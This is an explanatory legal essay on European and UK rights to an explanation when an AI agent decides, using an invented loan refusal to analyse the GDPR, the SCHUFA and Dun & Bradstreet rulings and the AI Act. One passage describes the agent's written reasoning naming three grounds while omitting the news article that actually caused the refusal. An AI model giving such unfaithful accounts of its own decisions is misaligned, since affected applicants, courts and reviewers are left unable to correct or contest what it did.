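# The right to an explanation when an AI agent makes the decision

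## How an AI agent reaches a decision and why the law asks for reasons

A right to an explanation entitles a person to learn why an organisation decided against them. Several bodies of law grant it in some form. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, covers decisions that computers make without real human involvement. The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanations where an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and public authorities in many countries must give reasons when they turn down a citizen's application. Most of these rules assume that the decision-maker is either a human official or a statistical model that turns a fixed set of data into a score.

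An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own tool calls and reacting to their results. A tool call is a request to another system, such as a database, a search engine, a calculator or another model. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add to their definition that people check the system far less often than it acts. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty with agents to the fact that the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. An organisation may therefore have to explain a decision reached by a procedure it never specified.

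### The agent loop

An AI agent combines two pieces of software. A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, only generates text. A surrounding program, called the harness, supplies the model with instructions and carries out the requests in its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model processes this text, which is its context, and may write out some reasoning before producing either a final message or a tool call. The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

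Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its agent software. A user asks Claude to fix failing tests in a program. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. On its fourth pass through the loop, it reports that the tests succeed. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and Claude might have opened other files if the first pass had produced a different error message.

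Each result is added to the prompt, so an early mistake affects all the later choices. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes an agent that sends a badly worded query to a database, receives incomplete data about a person, treats the data as complete and draws false conclusions, which lead to further wrong steps. A model can also take in only so much text at once. When the prompt nears that limit during a long task, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary, which may leave out specific instructions from early on. By its last step, an agent may be working from a paraphrase of a document it read at the start.

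### How a credit score differs

In 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, introduced a new score that shows the contrast clearly. SCHUFA awards points for twelve criteria and adds them up to a score between 100 and 999. A person with no payment defaults gets 264 points for that criterion, while a person whose default has been settled gets 100. The age of the oldest bank contract earns between 0 and 69 points, with the full 69 granted only after twenty years. Anyone with the twelve values and the table of points can recalculate the score. According to ntv's *Bericht* (2026), a German news report from September, SCHUFA also works with scores that consumers do not see, but these also come from formulas, which a court could order the bureau to produce.

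*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) writes a score as a function, *y = f(x)*, in which a single calculation *f* turns one set of inputs *x* into one result *y*. An agent's decision is the end of a trajectory, (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T), where *s* is the agent's state at each step, *a* is the action it takes and *o* is what it observes in return. The inputs at step five depend on the action at step four, so no complete list of inputs exists before the run begins.

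This difference affects the usual methods of explanation. Two of the best known, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a single output. Chaduvula and colleagues found that such methods ranked the inputs of an ordinary classification model in a stable order. On two sets of test tasks for agents, the same methods could show which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. Checking each run's log against a list of requirements worked better, and showed that agents had lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Because a language model did the checking and the figure is a correlation, it is more useful for locating a breakdown than for explaining why the agent acted as it did. A refused applicant also needs an explanation of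 one particular run, which averages over many runs cannot provide.

Running the agent again may not show how it reached its decision either. The AEPD observes that a delayed reply from an outside service, or one different word from the model, can change the whole plan. It attributes this to poor control over sources, versions and memory, and does not regard it as inherent in agents. An organisation can therefore address the problem, but this takes work that a credit bureau using a table of points doesn't have to do.

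### An invented loan application

In a January 2026 report, the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, found that organisations were already using AI agents for data entry and for the harder parts of customer service, where an agent may search several customer systems to check whether a complaint is valid. Judging a complaint is already a decision about a person, though usually a small one. The ICO also described possible uses in hiring, where agents could filter applicants and hold first interviews, and in insurance, where they could review claim records, flag signs of fraud and recommend an outcome. The British government is exploring agents for some public services by 2027, with early experiments in employment advice. Some people the ICO consulted expected finance, law and medicine to adopt agents more slowly, because errors there can bring legal liability.

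The following case is invented, but current agents could carry out each part of it. Ms Novak applies to a bank for a loan of 12,000 euros over 48 months. The bank has given an agent access to its records, the web and a calculator, and has told it to decide on applications under the bank's lending policy. The agent takes 14 steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the application | 12,000 euros; monthly instalment of 287 euros |
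| 2 | Requests the credit file | One late card payment, since settled; an older loan at 160 euros a month |
| 3 | Requests bank statements, months 1 to 3 | Net salary of 2,400 euros a month; rent of 850 euros |
| 4 | Requests bank statements, months 4 to 6 | The same salary and rent |
| 5 | Searches the web for the employer | A page of results |
| 6 | Opens the employer's website | Nothing of use |
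| 7 | Opens a news article | Job cuts at a company of that name |
| 8 | Asks a separate fraud-scoring agent | A score of 41 out of 100 |
| 9 | Searches the lending policy | Sections on affordability and insecure employment |
| 10 | Reads the section on affordability | At least 150 euros a month must remain after all costs |
| 11 | Calculates, with standard living costs of 900 euros | 203 euros remain |
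| 12 | Reads the section on insecure employment | The lender may count only 90 per cent of income |
| 13 | Calculates again at 90 per cent | 37 euros short |
| 14 | Refuses the loan and writes the letter | |

Even with the same model and the same instructions from the bank, seven inputs could have been different: the application, the credit file, the bank statements, the news article, the fraud score, the lending policy and the standard figure for living costs. Changing some of these would have changed a number, while changing others would have changed which steps the agent took. For example, if the search engine had ranked its results in another order, Ms Novak's case might not have included steps 7, 12 and 13. In Anthropic's software, a subordinate agent returns only its final response to the agent that called it. If the bank's system works the same way, the agent deciding the application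 receives the fraud score of 41 without any of the work behind it.

### Four things that look like the reason

Suppose Ms Novak asks why the bank refused. Four different things might pass for the answer.

The trace is the full record of the decision: inputs, instructions, written reasoning, tool calls, results and final output. It contains everything in the table and much more. It doesn't mark which steps were important, so the useless website at step 6 takes up as much room as the article at step 7. The ICO expects that understanding the reasoning behind an agent's actions may require an intensive investigation of its logs.

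The model's written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is the text it produces on the way to its answer. Before step 14, for example, the model writes that a late card payment, a middling fraud score and a tight budget together make the loan too risky. The bank may not hold this text in full. In Bolin's account of Codex, OpenAI's service returns the reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The text may also be untrue, however fluent it is. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that it is the system's own report and can differ from the causes of its behaviour, while Reed and colleagues hold that reliable information on how and why an agent decided is not available.

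Ms Novak's letter reads: "Your income does not leave enough after your existing commitments." This is a stated reason, meaning a reason given to the affected person, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The actual cause is whatever produced the refusal. Because this case is invented, we can stipulate that without the news article the agent would have kept to its first calculation, found 203 euros left over and approved the loan. The article was about a different company with the same name as her employer.

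The letter reports the second calculation correctly but leaves out what prompted it. The written reasoning names three grounds and omits the one that mattered. The trace does include the article, and a reader who compared steps 11 and 13 could work out its effect, but only because the agent happened to use a calculator. If the model had weighed the job cuts without one, the record would show an article and a refusal with no visible link between them. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the decision. The letter and the written reasoning are both plausible, but neither is faithful. Syed and colleagues distinguish opaque reasoning, such as a loan decision that nobody can audit, from stated reasons that do not reflect the process that led to the output, and they treat the two as separate failures of transparency.

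### What the reasons are for

Societies have long known that officials and managers make mistakes. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, notes that liberal democracies respond with standard procedures and appeals open to public scrutiny. Knowing the reasons for a decision lets people use those procedures. How much Ms Novak needs to know depends on what she wants to do with the reasons.

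To correct an error, she needs to know which facts the bank relied on and where they came from. One sentence saying that the bank relied on job cuts at her employer would be enough for her to reply the same day that she works for another firm. A description of the model's inner workings would not help her do this.

Contesting the decision requires more information. If the article had been about the right company, Ms Novak might accept every fact and still object that a newspaper report should not reduce a permanent employee's assessed income by a tenth. She would have to know that the policy permits the reduction but does not require it, that the agent chose to apply it, and that she would have passed without it.

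If she wants a better result next time, the most useful explanation is a counterfactual, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. By the agent's second calculation, she could have borrowed just under 4,200 euros over the same period. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the reduced income is correct, so the figure would lead her to seek a smaller loan when she ought to be disputing the article.

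A court that reviews the refusal wants to know whether the bank decided lawfully, on relevant facts and without discrimination. It needs the reasons that led to the decision, and records to test them against. An explanation written after the complaint arrives might justify the refusal and still describe a decision the agent never made. Whether the stated reason was the actual cause therefore matters a great deal to the court, though an applicant with a wrong entry in her file often doesn't need to know.

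Douglas argues that methods that explain a complex model after the event only approximate it and may lead people to trust it more than they should. He would therefore leave fully automated decisions to models simple enough to follow from input to output, such as decision trees. His argument is strong when a person contests how the system weighed the facts, or when a judge has to know what determined the decision, but weaker when the system simply got a fact wrong. A complete and accurate list of what the agent looked up would have saved Ms Novak's application, however hard the model was to understand.

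### The dispute over the GDPR

Scholars disagreed for years over whether European law gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The GDPR's binding articles never use the phrase "right to explanation". Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but only recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached.

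In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded from this that the right did not exist. They read the articles as entitling people to a general description of how a system works, which an organisation could write before it had decided anything, and not to the reasons for an individual result. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that meaningful information about the logic is an explanation, whatever it is called, and that it must at least enable people to exercise their other rights. They also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because if the same inputs always give the same result, a full account of the system, together with the person's data, already explains the decision. That argument works for SCHUFA's table of points but much less well for an agent, because Ms Novak could not learn from a full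 description of the software which article the search engine happened to return.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, also in 2017, thought the right uncertain and, more importantly, probably the wrong remedy. Few people have the time or knowledge to use an explanation, and Edwards and Veale feared that a formal right would create an illusion of control. They put more hope in duties that bind organisations before any individual complains, such as impact assessments and certification. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that the GDPR does give a right to an explanation. That September, Douglas found experts still debating how much "meaningful information" has to contain.

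## Finding the decision in the chain and the duties it triggers

Ms Novak's right to demand reasons under the GDPR depends on whether the bank took the kind of decision that the law covers. Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, split this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

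If the decision meets Article 22's conditions, the bank owes the person more than an explanation. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. The organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must also be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 adds the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

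### Applying Article 22 to the 14 steps

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". Recital 71 says the term may include "a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so step 14 clearly qualifies. Steps 1 to 4 only gather documents. Steps 12 and 13 are harder to classify, because the agent's choice to apply the optional deduction from Ms Novak's income turned an approval into a refusal.

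Ms Novak would gain little by treating that choice as a separate decision, because the same bank is responsible for the deduction and the refusal, and information about the logic of the refusal has to cover the deduction anyway. Dividing the chain matters more when another firm carries out a step and does not disclose the details, or when a person joins the process after that step. It also matters when a step has consequences of its own, so one chain can contain several decisions. If the fraud-scoring agent entered Ms Novak in a register that other lenders consult, the entry could harm her even if this bank gave her the loan.

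No person takes part in any of the 14 steps, so the refusal is solely automated. Bank staff wrote the lending policy and the agent's instructions, but people design every automated system, and writing the rules does not involve them in individual decisions. The AEPD stresses that an agent's degree of autonomy depends on how the organisation designs human intervention and how that intervention works in practice. Article 22 does not apply to every use of an agent. The AEPD's example is an agent that searches the web for events and sends employees summaries matched to their declared interests.

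A decision need not have a legal effect if it has a similarly significant one. This matters here because Ms Novak had no right to the loan, so it is debatable whether refusing it had a legal effect. The AEPD takes its test for a similarly significant effect from guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact or, in the most extreme cases, to exclude people or discriminate against them. Refusing someone a loan of 12,000 euros easily meets that test.

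The bank statements at steps 3 and 4 can also reveal sensitive data, because six months of payments may include trade union dues, a donation to a church or a bill from a clinic. Article 22(4) forbids solely automated decisions based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require safeguards. None of the twelve criteria in SCHUFA's table covers a clinic's bill, but an agent that reads whole statements will eventually come across one, and the bank must be able to show that the bill played no part in the result.

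### The SCHUFA judgment

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual elements and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse declined to intervene in 2020. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

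The CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. It held that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated or that it was profiling, the GDPR's term for the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. To assess the score's effect, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

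The CJEU supported this reading by considering who holds the information. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might have to explain it but generally could not, because it did not have the details. The court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that firms would get around Article 22. The same gap exists at step 8 of the loan case, where the deciding agent receives only the fraud score.

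The judgment's effect is less clear when a clerk must sign the agent's recommendations. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an analysis from a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 22 can now apply to a fully automated part of a decision if that part plays a determining role. A signature at the end would then not be enough to avoid the rule. A bank could reply that the CJEU dealt with three separate parties, and that there is no comparable gap when one bank holds the whole trace. The distinction is fair, but the judges derived their broad meaning of "decision" from the wording of the GDPR before they turned to the gap, so a bank that relies on it takes a considerable legal risk.

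### A fraud score, a ranking and an abandoned file

The news article decided Ms Novak's case, not her fraud score of 41. A court following the SCHUFA judgment would still want to know how the bank generally treats such scores. If the agent refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score above 70 for fraud, each of those scores is probably a decision in itself. But applicants who score 41 may mostly get their loans. The judgment dealt with scores bad enough to get an application refused, and it doesn't settle whether a middling score from the same supplier is also a decision. The bank could at least establish how it treats different scores by comparing refusal rates across the range.

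A subordinate agent might only rank applications, say 200 of them, for the bank's staff. If the staff get through all 200 within a week, an applicant in 180th place loses a few days. If the bank has money for only 50 loans and lends from the top of the list, 180th place amounts to a refusal, and nobody will read the file. The same ranking software makes a decision in the second case and hardly makes one in the first. The search engine at step 5 also produced a ranking that changed the outcome, but it ranked web pages and did not evaluate Ms Novak, so its ranking is part of the logic of the refusal rather than a separate decision.

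An agent can also end a case without refusing anything. If the request for bank statements at step 3 returns an error, the agent might mark the application as incomplete and close it, without sending Ms Novak a letter. The CJEU's broad wording, which includes acts and measures, can cover closing a file, and she goes without the 12,000 euros just as she would after a refusal. One objection is that a technical fault is not a decision based on anything. This is convincing if the whole system crashes and staff restart it the next morning, but much weaker if the agent received the error message and closed the file when it could have tried again.

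In practice, Ms Novak may not know there is anything to ask about. A bank can find such cases by comparing the number of applications it opened with the number of answers it sent.

### When human approval is real

Suppose the bank requires a clerk to approve each recommendation before a letter goes out. Under the 2017 guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token gesture doesn't count. If the clerk sees only the letter and the calculation at step 13, she will find the arithmetic correct and approve the refusal. To have any real influence, she needs to see the news article, know that the deduction was optional and have time to check the employer's name. The AEPD suggests that an organisation could also hide certain personal details from the reviewer to avoid bias.

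Banks may want to use statistics to show that their reviewers are doing more than signing. A low override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping, because it doesn't account for how many recommendations were wrong. Say the clerk overturned 3 of 400 recommendations last quarter, or 0.75 per cent, and was right each time. If the agent made 4 mistakes, she caught three-quarters of them, but if it made 40, she missed 37. The rate also depends on which cases are counted. If only 100 of the 400 recommendations were refusals and all three corrections came from that group, she overturned 3 per cent of the refusals.

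The figure also shows that the bank followed the agent in 397 of 400 cases, which resembles the "almost all cases" of the SCHUFA judgment, as an applicant's lawyer would certainly point out. High agreement is evidence of strong reliance, but a careful clerk who studied each file before seeing the recommendation would also agree with an accurate agent most of the time.

A better test is for the bank to plant 20 files with known errors, some with an article about the wrong company, and count how many the clerk stops. Catching 17 would be good evidence that she influences the decisions, but catching only 2 would suggest that she mostly signs. The bank could also measure how long she spends on each file. If she clears 400 files in 20 hours, she has three minutes for each, which is too little to read six months of bank statements and the rest of the trace. Even a good result describes only her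 work in general. To show that Ms Novak's refusal was not solely automated, the bank needs a record of what the clerk examined in that file.

### The British rules

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU rule. Section 80 of its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

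The bigger change is that the general prohibition has gone. A British bank that lets an agent decide on loans may rely on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Strict limits remain for sensitive data. In Britain, an applicant in Ms Novak's position could still ask about the decision, but she couldn't argue that the bank needed one of the three EU exceptions before automating it. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

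In its January report on agents, the ICO expects automated decisions to increase as agents take on more complex tasks. It also expects that it will be hard to work out which firm in a supply chain is responsible for what. The AEPD adds that agents can do harm through actions that fall outside Article 22, such as emailing personal data to the wrong person. It recommends designing some of an agent's actions so that the organisation can reverse them. That would help when an agent closes an application by mistake, whether or not closing it was legally a decision.

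### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The GDPR's rule leaves out decisions that a person really takes, even if an AI system did nearly all the preparation. Article 86 of the AI Act covers these as well. It places the duty on the deployer, which uses the AI system under its own authority, rather than on the provider that developed it. An affected person can demand an explanation if the deployer based a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the clerk had studied the whole file and agreed with the agent, Ms Novak would have no rights under Article 22 of the GDPR but could rely on Article 86.

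The system's use must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers high-risk uses in areas such as education, hiring, essential services and policing. Article 86 excludes one Annex III area, critical infrastructure. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, but that entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. The bank's main agent would therefore count as high-risk, while the fraud-scoring agent might not if assessed separately. The bank would still have to explain the loan decision, including any use it made of the fraud score.

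AlgoSoc worries about another exemption. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment. Firms make this judgment about their own systems, and a firm that decides its system is not high-risk also escapes Article 86. The danger is smaller in lending because, under the same article, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A subordinate agent that converts bank statements into a table might qualify, but the agent that evaluates Ms Novak would not.

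Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 adds little where the GDPR applies, especially since the SCHUFA judgment widened Article 22. It considers Article 86 more useful for decisions on public benefits, which officials often make with the help of software, and for systems that use non-personal data. Article 86 also has the advantage of letting people ask the decision-maker directly, without starting legal proceedings.

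### When Article 86 takes effect

The EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026, but it takes some work to establish whether that includes Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in Article 113. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the requirements for them, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The Act's general starting date remains 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the same two dates in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists credit scoring among the uses that benefit from the delay.

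The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, places Article 86 among the remedies in Chapter IX, not in Chapter III. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. On that basis, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The purpose of the delay is also an argument for this date. In recital 40, the European Union justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and a bank can explain a refusal without either.

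However, Article 86 covers only decisions based on "a high-risk AI system", and Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, has been postponed. Before December 2027, a bank can argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Ms Novak could answer that Annex III has already been published and that anyone can check whether it lists credit assessment.

The amended Article 111(2) largely resolves the matter in the bank's favour. It applies the Act to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that came onto the market or into service before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the systems undergo significant design changes on or after that date. Any agent that refuses a loan before 2 December 2027 must have been in service before then, and it cannot yet have undergone a design change on or after that date. The wording is imperfect because other sections of Chapter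 III started to apply earlier, but recital 39 refers to the "relevant provisions", which for a lending agent are the postponed ones. The better reading is that Article 86 is formally in force but gives Ms Novak nothing she can use before 2 December 2027.

The same provision could delay her right well beyond that date. If the bank's agent was in service before the deadline and its design stays the same, the bank remains exempt. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no final date. Few banks are likely to leave an agent unchanged for years, since better models appear every few months. Replacing the underlying model could well be a significant design change, but it is harder to say whether rewriting the agent's instructions would be.

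### The proposal to amend Article 22

Until then, Ms Novak depends on the GDPR, which the EU is also negotiating to change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The package's AI part, which delayed the AI Act, is now law, but its data protection part is not. That part would change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It would also clarify the contract exception, which lets a bank automate a decision if this is "necessary" for a contract. Critics can object that automation is never necessary when a clerk could do the job. The proposal would settle this old dispute by making the availability of a clerk irrelevant.

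Member states were divided over this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* of March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. By June, part of the proposal was back in the draft. Recital 38 in the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) describes Article 22 as a right again, but keeps the point about necessity, that a bank may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the bank should use the least intrusive one. That could count against an agent that searches the news for an applicant's employer if one that reads only the bank's own records would work equally well.

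The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported changes on sensitive data, AI training and cookies, but did not mention Article 22. The June draft shows where the member states were heading, but may differ from the text they agreed. According to White, negotiations between the Council, Commission and Parliament could begin only once Parliament had settled its position. The existing Article 22 continues to apply in the meantime.

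The amendment in the June draft would affect Ms Novak less than the debate suggests. It would make using an agent easier for the bank to justify, but the recital doesn't remove her right to contest the decision or learn about its logic.

### Which firm owes the explanation

Several firms may have contributed to the refusal. The GDPR puts the duty on the controller, the organisation that determines the purposes and means of using the personal data. For the loan, the controller is the bank, which can't blame the agent for choosing to read the news article. The AEPD treats agents as a means of processing data. It traces the data they access back to how the organisation designed and configured them, to the people who gave them instructions, and at the very least to the organisation's choice of such a system.

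Under the SCHUFA judgment, a company that supplies a score can be a second controller with its own duties under Article 22. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that a credit agency must itself comply with Article 22 if lenders rely heavily on its scores. The law firm Bristows draws the same conclusion about service providers that generate scores in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* An outside firm that designed the fraud-scoring agent's score for its own business would therefore be a controller if the bank drew strongly on that score. If the firm only ran the bank's method on the bank's instructions, it would be a processor, and the duty to Ms Novak would stay with the bank.

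The company that supplies the language model is usually a processor as well, even though the bank may rely on the model's output more heavily than lenders rely on SCHUFA's scores. The question put to the CJEU concerned a score that one controller passed to another, and SCHUFA had developed its own method of judging creditworthiness. A model provider that processes the bank's text on the bank's instructions has not developed such a method. It would become a controller for any use of Ms Novak's data for its own purposes, such as training new models.

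| Firm | Duty to Ms Novak under the GDPR | Duty to her under Article 86, once it has effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Must explain the refusal if it was solely automated | Must explain a decision based on the agent's output, unless the GDPR already gives her that right |
| Supplier of its own fraud score | Must explain the score if the bank draws strongly on it | None for the bank's decision |
| Supplier running the bank's scoring method | None of its own; helps the bank to answer | None for the bank's decision |
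| Model provider | Usually none of its own; helps the bank to answer | None for the bank's decision |

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a bank also becomes a provider if it gives a high-risk task, such as assessing creditworthiness, to a general-purpose system that was not high-risk. Once the postponed rules apply, the bank would have to produce the technical documentation itself, even though it did not train the model and may know little about how it works.

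## What European data protection and AI law require an explanation to say

The leading ruling on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). The case concerned a credit score and arose from a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The ruling's tests apply to any solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, including the refusal of Ms Novak's loan, although the judgment does not mention AI agents.

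### A refusal that contradicted the score

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman called CK in the court papers, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) that she was not creditworthy. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic involved. D&B challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for CK to understand how D&B had arrived at the score.

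CK had won, but D&B sent her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information D&B had given her did not fit the facts. It showed that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court asked an expert what D&B had to disclose to CK. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check all this, D&B would also have to disclose other people's results. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an opinion by the CJEU's Advocate General (an independent adviser), puts the number at 25 or more comparable cases, none of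 them anonymised. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The CJEU compared the GDPR's language versions, some of which call for useful or relevant information and others for important or intelligible information. It held that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation has to be both informative and easy to follow. The court also considered why people need an explanation, and said in paragraph 56 of the judgment that the right to contest an automated decision does not fully serve its purpose if people cannot first understand the reasons for the decision.

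Paragraph 58 contains the main test. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result, and must do so in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

The words "actually applied" require more of a bank that uses an agent than of a credit bureau that uses a fixed formula. The bureau applies the same formula to everybody, so describing the formula also describes what happened. The bank's lending policy only sets out what the agent may do. The policy permitted a deduction for insecure employment, and the agent chose to make one. A letter that only summarised the policy would leave out that choice. A plausible account that the model wrote afterwards would also fail, unless it happened to be true. Paragraph 58 in effect requires a faithful explanation, although the CJEU does not use the word "faithful".

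Richard de la Tour went further in points 68 and 71 of his opinion, arguing that people must be able to check for themselves whether there is "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The CJEU did not adopt this wording. It discussed checking only the accuracy of personal data, which it assigned to the general right of access in paragraph 63. Ms Novak is therefore entitled to a true account, but the judgment does not clearly entitle her to the means of testing it. If an agent made the decision, she would probably need an authority or a court to test the account for her.

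### The other tests and the loan

Under paragraph 59, neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible enough explanation. Ms Novak's bank could therefore not satisfy the GDPR by sending her the agent's source code or its trace. Even the table of 14 steps would probably fail on its own, because she would have to work out for herself which steps led to the refusal of her loan.

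Under paragraph 61, Ms Novak must be able to understand which of her personal data the bank used, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the bank from telling her. The list would include her application, her credit file, six months of bank statements, her employer's name and the fraud score. The bank should also mention the news article, even though it concerned another company and contained nothing about her, because paragraph 42 describes the logic involved as covering the use of "personal data and other data". The agent also concluded from the article that her job was insecure, and that conclusion is information about her.

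Paragraph 62 may allow the bank to give a one-sentence explanation. The CJEU accepted that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. For an agent's decision, such a counterfactual can be correct and still mislead. The deduction raised the net monthly salary Ms Novak needed from 2,347 euros to about 2,608. She earns 2,400, so she would have met the requirement without it. A bank that varied only her salary would give her the higher figure, and she would never learn that the agent had doubted her job. Paragraph 62 is also cautiously worded and concerns profiling like D&B's, so a bank should not treat it as permission to ignore what paragraph 58 requires.

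Under paragraph 65, D&B also had to explain the difference between the favourable result it had reported to CK and the profile that led to the refusal. Ms Novak could be in a similar position if she obtained a copy of her data, which might include the calculation at step 11. That calculation left her with 203 euros, comfortably above the bank's minimum of 150. The bank would then have to explain why the agent had calculated again at 90 per cent, and it could not do so truthfully without mentioning the article. However, this safeguard depends on a visible contradiction. If the agent had made only the second calculation, nothing in the figures would have prompted her to ask.

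### Completeness against brevity

Unlike D&B, the bank cannot easily give an explanation that is both complete and concise. Ms Novak's trace, with the bank statements, the credit file, the web pages and the model's written reasoning, might run to 90 pages. Someone would have to decide what to leave out of a shorter version, and they may leave out the part that the agent actually applied. The bank's original letter, for example, was intelligible but omitted the article.

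*Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a study for Austria's social affairs ministry, concludes that an explanation under the AI Act need not be complete, because people are entitled only to a clear and meaningful one, and long lists of parameters could make it harder to understand. This is convincing for a scoring model with 300 inputs, most of which barely affect the score, but less so for an agent, because one page of search results can change everything it does afterwards.

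The purpose of the right helps determine what the letter should include. If Ms Novak must be able to contest the refusal, the letter should give each fact or choice that changed the result, its source, and whether the bank's rules required it. The letter must therefore mention the article but can omit the employer's website at step 6. Before it can write such a letter, the bank must find out which steps changed the result.

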